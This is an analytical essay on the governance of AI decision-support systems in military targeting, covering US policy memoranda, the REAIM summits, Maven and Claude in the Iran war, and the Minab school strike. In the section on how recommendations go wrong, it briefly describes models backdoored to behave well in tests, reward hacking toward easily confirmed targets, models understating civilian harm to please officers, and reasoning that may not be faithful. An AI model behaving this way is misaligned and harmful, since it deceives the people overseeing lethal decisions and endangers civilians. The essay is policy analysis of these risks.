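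She worried most about prediction. If AI lets each side foresee the other's plans, and each knows the other can, that knowledge might deter an attack. It might also tempt a government to strike first, months before the attack it expects, and call this self-defence. She thought such a government would say it was acting on intelligence, even if that was only a model's forecast. Her example, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, doesn't settle whether prediction deters attacks or encourages first strikes. Washington warned publicly that the invasion was coming, but the warning didn't deter Russia, and nobody struck first.

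Another risk was that allies would be unable to fight together. During the war on terror, she said, different readings of the law had sometimes impeded joint counterterrorism operations by the United States and its European partners. The same could happen if one ally's software proposes a target that another ally's lawyers would reject. This gives governments a military reason to agree on concrete cases, which may persuade defence ministries that wouldn't act for humanitarian reasons alone. She also expected AI to weaken the international ban on using force by making it easier to resort to force, as drones had, and by increasing the pace and scope of war.

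### Biden's memorandum

On 24 October 2024 the White House released Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It came close to the government-wide policy that Rosen had called for a year earlier, and it covered the intelligence agencies.

The memorandum created a category of "high impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision that could seriously endanger national security, human rights, safety or similar interests. Agencies using such systems had to weigh the risks against the benefits, check the quality of the data, test the software, train and supervise its users, and keep monitoring it. They also had to send the national security adviser an updated inventory of these systems every year. Software that produces target lists which officers approve in seconds ought to qualify. But the agency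 itself would make the initial decision, and it could argue that the software was only one source among several and so not a principal basis for the strike.

Rosen welcomed the common rules the next day in a Just Security forum, calling the release a "watershed moment" after years in which each agency had followed its own procedures. She objected mainly that agencies could waive the safeguards when they judged a mission important enough. With no mandatory outside board to check them, the intelligence agencies would be judging their own compliance. She also disliked how the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had presented the memorandum as part of a competition that America must win, because she thought this would make agreement with China harder.

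Others in the forum shared her concern about oversight. Ashley Deeks, a former White House lawyer, pointed out that agencies didn't have to report anything to Congress. She suggested that the National Security Council lead an interagency review of high-impact operations, as reportedly happens with targeted killings. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted two safeguards that Rosen's comment doesn't mention. The government had to publish the total number of waivers, and civil liberties officials had to include the reasons for them in their annual reports. Patel said she would wait to see how much those reports revealed, noting that earlier ones had often been sanitised. She also warned that the whole scheme might not survive a change of president.

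### Policy, treaty or neither?

Patel's warning points to a tension in Rosen's work. In October 2023, Rosen had argued that policy was no substitute for law, since presidents could secretly suspend the rules on drone strikes. By August 2024, she thought the answer "may lie more at the level of policy than law". A month later, in the Carnegie Council article, she wrote that drone warfare suggested non-binding tools might work better in practice.

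This is partly a change of subject. The law she defended in 2023 was existing human rights law, and in 2024 she still insisted that it applies outside armed conflict. She had given up on a new treaty, because its prospects "appear slim" when states are unwilling to ban useful technology or reveal how they use it. She could consistently hold that existing law binds, that a new treaty is unlikely, and that policy must fill the gap in the meantime. But this doesn't explain why non-binding rules would work *better*. The Carnegie article gives no example from the drone wars, and her earlier writing had given several reasons to think the opposite.

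Her August article also doesn't mention an ordinary act of Congress, which doesn't need China's agreement and which a president can't cancel alone. Deeks had already argued for a statute on high-risk national security AI.

Thompson Chengeta, a professor of international law who also wrote in the forum, accepted that non-binding declarations are a useful step but argued that only binding treaties can fill the legal gap. He proposed a framework convention on military AI that would set general duties and leave particular technologies, such as autonomous weapons, to separate protocols. States could then agree on the easier parts first.

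Chengeta also thought that non-binding rules can weaken binding ones. The Political Declaration tells states to "minimize unintended bias", whereas human rights law requires them to eliminate discrimination, intentional or not. If officials come to treat the Declaration as the standard, they may settle for less than the law requires. His claim that the Declaration focuses exclusively on humanitarian law was less fair. Humanitarian law is the only branch it names, but it requires compliance with all applicable international law.

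His contribution doesn't address Rosen's problem of verification. States sometimes make treaties they can't verify. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it for years. Such a treaty still gives governments a standard for condemning violators, but it is unlikely to reassure a general who thinks the other side is cheating.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London starts from that general's position. By Rosen's account, he argued that AI will change the balance of power between states, and that it may therefore be responsible to regulate no further than the law already requires. A country that accepts stricter limits could lose a war to one that doesn't. This is a serious objection to any rule that slows down missile defence against an equally advanced enemy. It is a much weaker objection to requiring a longer review before bombing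 a junior fighter in his home, or to keeping records of mistaken targets, which would probably improve the software. As Rosen had pointed out, it is also unclear what the law already requires, so even a government that followed Payne's advice would need to work that out.

### The record since 2024

Biden's memorandum lasted less than two years. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" it "and associated guidance". The new memorandum gives officials 90 days to write a new policy on AI in national security systems. It makes commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting civil liberties and privacy, but does not create the outside oversight that Rosen wanted.

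Opinions differ on how much this changed. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped write the Biden-era policies, saw "a lot more continuity here than change", according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. The new memorandum still calls for testing and for systems that people can control. EPIC, a US privacy group, said in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum paid "lip service" to rights. One notable difference for people abroad who might become targets is that Biden told agencies to follow international humanitarian and human rights law, while Trump's text refers only to "applicable laws". Those obligations still exist, even though the new memorandum doesn't name them.

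Rosen's 2023 warning about policy has therefore proved more accurate than her 2024 hopes for it. Trump did not need to suspend the rules in secret. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, urged Congress to put the new memorandum's main safeguards into law.

The international part of her plan also suffered setbacks. Work on the Political Declaration stopped after the change of administration in 2025, according to Just Security's preview of the third REAIM summit. That October, the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI that it had previously supported, saying the resolution risked leading to a "global governance regime". The summit met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and support fell sharply.

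| Summit | Outcome document | Countries endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

Horowitz and Kahn report in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that only 35 countries had endorsed the 2026 document when the summit closed. A later list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 45. Israel and Russia are not on it either. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 85 states at the meeting and noted no sign of a fourth summit.

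The REAIM document includes some of what Rosen had asked for. It states that decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgement, and it encourages audit trails and help for developing countries. Its provisions on legal reviews are weaker than her proposals. It invites states to share their *methods* of review where national security allows, whereas Rosen wanted them to share the reviews themselves in redacted form. It also calls for reviews only of "weapons, means, and methods of warfare", so it remains unclear whether decision-support software is covered.

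The summit weakens her case for preferring policy to a treaty. She had expected non-binding agreements to succeed where a treaty could not, but the largest military powers have now turned those down too. Horowitz and Kahn think middle powers should carry on anyway and take over the training and technical help that the Political Declaration used to provide. That could improve practice in the countries that take part, but it would not change American, Chinese or Israeli targeting.

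Treaty talks have progressed a little. On 21 November 2026, after a week of negotiations in Geneva, governments agreed to spend two years working out rules for lethal autonomous weapons. The rules could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross had wanted binding rules drafted within a year, and the United States had proposed five years of talks on non-binding ones. Rosen's forecast that a treaty was unlikely still looks sound, but the question is more open than when she wrote.

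If the Geneva talks fail, supporters could take a treaty to the UN General Assembly, where no single country can block it. Most of the world's governments adopted a ban on nuclear weapons this way in 2017, without any of the nuclear-armed states. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would technically prove Rosen wrong, but it would not bind the leading military powers.

It also probably wouldn't cover decision-support systems such as Gospel, as Rosen noted in 2023, and it might delay rules for them. Just Security predicted in its preview of the 2026 summit that if states negotiate on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly, they are unlikely to agree to a second formal process on military AI more broadly.

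## Decision-support systems in the US military (2025 and 2026)

Pentagon policy has much the same gap that Rosen saw in the treaty talks. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023, covers lethal autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only what a person has selected. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive leaves out AI decision-support systems.

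This policy memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, mentions the war in Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. IAPS last changed the page on 9 April, according to its site index.

The memo says this software has attracted little scrutiny because of a "flawed presumption" that the software preserves human judgement by shaping decisions rather than carrying them out. In response, it repeats Rosen's point from 2023 that the software narrows the choices before a person sees them.

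Their reading of the directive seems right. In June 2026 a House committee proposed extending it to systems used for planning and choosing targets, and Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. If the directive already covered such systems, the change would be small.

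### How a recommendation can go wrong

The memo describes an imagined strike. Analysts ask a system to find targets, and it combines intercepted calls, satellite images and local people's social media posts. It returns a ranked list of targets, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each. An analyst picks one, and the system suggests which aircraft and munitions to use. Then the target prepares to move. The only weapon close enough has a larger blast, so the system raises its estimate of civilian harm, and an officer, a commander and a military lawyer weigh that against the risk of letting the target escape.

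All three rely on the same estimate. Suppose the system estimates two civilian deaths when the true figure is twelve. Even if people make the decision and apply the law properly, a conscientious lawyer may approve a strike that she would have refused had she known the true figure.

An enemy could cause such an error by corrupting the system's training data or feeding the system false sensor readings. An enemy might also tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but changes its behaviour when a particular trigger appears in the field.

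Errors can also arise without enemy action. If training rewards a system for suggesting targets that analysts later confirm, it may learn to favor minor targets that are easy to confirm. A model may also output what officers want to hear, for example by understating civilian harm when an accurate estimate would hinder the mission.

Escalation is harder to notice because each recommendation may look sensible. A system that ranks targets by military value might rank a command post highly without giving enough weight to the fact that the enemy also controls its nuclear forces from there. If an officer approves the strike, the enemy could mistake an attack on a headquarters for the start of an attempt to disarm it. The memo cites research on simulated nuclear crises in which advanced language models tended to escalate when time was short.

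According to the memo, users can make all of this worse through automation bias, confirmation bias and the habit of letting the system reason for them. Over time, analysts may lose the skill they need to check its output.

The memo says that the technical failures researchers have seen in experiments "could plausibly" affect military systems, but it documents no case from a war. There is better evidence for simpler failures. In early tests, the Pentagon's Maven software identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and Maven's accuracy was only 30 percent in snow, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Those results are old, but they show how far accuracy can fall when conditions change.

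### The four recommendations

The memo gives no costs for its proposals, though some are easy to see.

The first proposal is to revise Directive 3000.09 so that one named person in the chain of command is accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle. The military would keep logs and the model's written reasoning, and its lawyers would have to review the software as a "means or method of warfare". Article 36 leaves open whether the software counts as one, and the revision would settle that question for the United States.

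Naming one person deals with the problem after the Kabul strike, when nobody was punished. But the named officer could become a scapegoat, as Bo feared, unless they have enough time and authority to say no.

Careful review takes time. If a review takes 30 minutes and happens at four stages, 1,000 targets need 2,000 hours of work, or 250 eight-hour shifts. A large headquarters could manage that over several weeks of planning, but would struggle to review targets that appear during the fighting. The memo also doesn't define "carefully", so a commander in a hurry could claim that a brief look was enough.

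The request for written reasoning is a change from 2023, when Rosen expected little from explainability. Language models can write out their steps in ordinary words for an investigator to read, but those steps may not be what produced the answer. The memo asks for "faithful" reasoning, which developers can't yet guarantee.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways' second recommendation is more money for research and testing. Congress has already required a standard framework for assessing military AI, and they want more testing before that framework is ready. They also want tools that find and repair tampering, a secure data centre, and simulated "military ranges" where testers can watch how a system behaves under time pressure. This would take specialist staff as well as money. The tests would also miss some failures, since a model that someone has tampered with may still behave well in them by design.

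Third, the Pentagon would set standards for buying these systems. Suppliers would have to show that their products resist manipulation and follow commanders' intent, and might have to provide the systems' reasoning in readable form. A buyer has the most influence before it signs the contract. But strict standards could delay purchases and might exclude the most capable model if its maker won't reveal how it reasons.

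The last is training for operators, commanders and technical staff. It is probably the easiest to introduce, but it does little for someone who has no time to apply it, or who already accepts the software's mistakes, as some Israeli officers reportedly did.

The memo is narrower than Rosen's earlier proposals, since a Pentagon directive doesn't bind the intelligence agencies. Its aim may be more realistic, because the Pentagon can revise its own directive without waiting for Congress, but a later defence secretary could reverse the change just as easily.

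### Maven and the war in Iran

The US campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, was the largest test so far of the software the memo describes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. A Washington Post report carried by The News explains that Maven, built by the data company Palantir, combines satellite images, surveillance and other classified intelligence. The military had already used Maven in the 2019 operation that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson cited in Just Security.

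The military had by then added large language models to its decision-support systems. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Anthropic's model Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours* cites a Washington Post report that before the first attack Maven, with Claude inside it, had proposed hundreds of targets, ranked them and supplied their coordinates.

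These accounts come mostly from unnamed sources and don't separate Claude's work from the rest of Maven's. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) stresses that Claude is part of a much larger system.

Official statements confirm less but carry more weight. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". In June the Pentagon's chief AI officer said under oath that a version of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had contributed to work in Maven. He said this work helped send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Just Security reports both statements, neither of which describes what a model recommended for any particular target.

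Vision of Humanity cites Central Command figures of 1,000 targets struck on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, an average of about 320 a day. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, counted 17,000 targets struck by the US and Israel over 40 days, or 425 a day, and called the pace "near unprecedented". That rate is close to Israel's in the first 35 days of the war in Gaza.

The first-day figure is weak evidence of how carefully anyone checked the targets, because the military had prepared some of them before the war and reviewers may have had days or weeks to check those. The pace is more worrying for targets found after the fighting began. The figure also doesn't show how many of the targets AI suggested.

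People approved each action, according to a GZERO report summarised in Particle.news' *Pentagon’s Battlefield AI Enters Legal Crossfire as Maven Drives Faster Targeting*. That leaves open who they were, what rank they held and how long they took, questions Rosen had asked Israel in 2023.

In its account of the Iran strikes, Responsible Statecraft quoted Rosen as saying that human reviews of machine decisions are "essentially perfunctory". She had told the magazine this on an earlier occasion, so it isn't evidence about Iran. The memo is more cautious, saying only that the Pentagon had moved towards widespread use of decision-support systems, "most recently in Iran", and that models such as Claude may not have been tested enough.

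### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. President Trump publicly blamed Iran. According to Klare, US officials told the New York Times that a military investigation had found the United States responsible.

The Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the results were still secret in July, when CNN reported that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, The Jerusalem Post). Lawmakers demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters). Just Security wrote at the time that nobody had publicly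 attributed the strike to an AI error, and that commanders had reportedly bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence.

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites a September Bloomberg report based on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials said that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI had all contributed to the strike. The headline overstates their account, since they named AI as one cause among several.

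This is the best evidence so far that AI contributed to the error, but it is thin, because the review is unpublished and the officials' account, as Erfan relays it, doesn't identify a system or a false output. AI might have proposed the school as a target, or it might have processed a target already on file while staff left the software to do checks that analysts would once have spent hours on.

Either would fit the memo's warning that "corrupt or outdated data" can pass straight through these systems into decisions to use force. For example, a building may stay in a target database long after a school has moved in. Software that relies on the entry will rank the building and suggest a missile. A human reviewer who looks at the same entry will find nothing wrong, so the review helps only if the reviewer also checks recent images or asks someone who knows the town.

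But changing the software would not fix some of the reported causes. According to Erfan, cuts had gutted the Pentagon's office for protecting civilians. If commanders also ignored a warning, then someone had done the check that Rosen wants and it made no difference. Her proposal for a named, accountable person seems more relevant to that failure than her proposal for more review. Logs would show whether the software had passed the warning on.

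### What Anthropic's limits left open

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how easily rules written for autonomous weapons can fail to cover decision-support systems. In February 2026 the two sides disagreed over safeguards in the company's contract. Anthropic's stated limits concerned fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon rejected them, declared the company a supply-chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI.

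Neither limit ruled out using Claude to recommend targets for a person to approve. Anthropic had set its limit in much the same place as Directive 3000.09. Yet an Anthropic official said the company worried most that it had not validated Claude for compiling target lists, according to Defense One (2026). The company also couldn't see how the military was using Claude, and learned only afterwards that it had helped plan the January raid on Venezuela.

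Hours before the first strikes on Iran, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, but it was so built into military systems that removing it would take months. If the Pentagon finds a fault in a model during a war, it may face the same choice between using the model anyway and losing part of its targeting system. This supports the memo's case for setting standards before a purchase.

### The case for speed and better use

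Many people who acknowledge these risks want the military to use AI better rather than use it less. *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that the age of AI warfare is "already here" and expects militaries to adopt AI agents next. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended in 2025 that commanders learn the limits of decision-support software and take practical steps to reduce its risks.

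Rosen and Anderson-Samways agree with much of this, since two of their four recommendations concern testing and training. But they also want a rule that someone must review every AI-generated target, even when that slows a campaign down. The disagreement is over whether commanders with good tools and training will take enough care when nobody requires it.

The Pentagon argues that speed wins battles. Central Command says AI sifts huge amounts of data in seconds and helps commanders decide faster. The Washington Post reports that the speed of the first attacks in Iran also limited the enemy's ability to strike back. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* cites David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, who argues that a targeting process built for fighting insurgents is unlikely to work in a war with China, where the pace and scale would be far greater.

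He has a point about mobile missile launchers, which can fire and disappear within minutes. The argument is much weaker for a building that has stood in the same place for years, such as the school in Minab, when the attacker chose the day the war began. The memo's proposed review does not distinguish between the two.

AI could also do some of the checking. The Belfer Center at Harvard describes systems that detect passing civilians or the symbols on humanitarian sites and can pause an attack. With recent images, such a tool might have flagged a school. But when software replaces staff, the military may lose checks it never wrote down. Clark points out that in conventional planning, many people with different expertise catch one another's mistakes. An AI system may use the same factors, but it is very hard to see how it weighed them.

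RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* argues that the ideas behind these tools are not new in the US and Israeli militaries, and that the greater concern is what happens as the tools become routine and people give up deliberation for speed. Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, supports congressional oversight but wants restrictions loosened promptly as the technology improves.

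### Congress takes up the gap

The House and Senate both put rules on military AI into their versions of the annual defence bill for 2027. Section 1524 of the House bill would make the Pentagon revise Directive 3000.09 to cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on using force. The section lists target development and the choice of weapons, so it closely matches the memo's first recommendation.

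The House text also has the advantage of avoiding much of the argument over what "autonomous weapons" means, because it describes what the software does. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, sees the lack of agreement on that term as a critical gap.

The Senate version is stricter but concentrates on the decision to attack. The comparison below draws on Just Security's analysis of the bills.

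| What the memo wants | Closest provision | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| One accountable person for each engagement | Senate: a clear, accountable human chain of command | Whether a named officer must answer for each attack |
| Careful review of every AI-generated target | Senate: people must be able to supervise, intervene in or stop the use of force | How long a review should take and how many targets one person may handle |
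| Logs and readable reasoning | House: auditability and traceability | Which records the military must keep |
| Legal review | Senate: an updated legal review of AI used in targeting | How human rights law applies outside armed conflict |
| Testing and buying standards | Senate: reviews before use and tests in realistic conditions | Whether tests must measure likely civilian harm |
| Training | Senate: teaching staff to question and override AI | How to counter automation bias |

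Neither version addresses the pace of operations, which may leave an officer who can stop any strike with a thousand of them to consider.

According to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, the full House had passed its bill by mid-October, but only the Armed Services Committee had passed the Senate's. The two chambers then have to agree on a single text, which they usually vote on in December or January. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) were still proposing questions for lawmakers to ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and the protection of civilians, in *Questions for Congress*. Even if the House provision survives, the Pentagon will write the detailed rules, including how much review a target needs.
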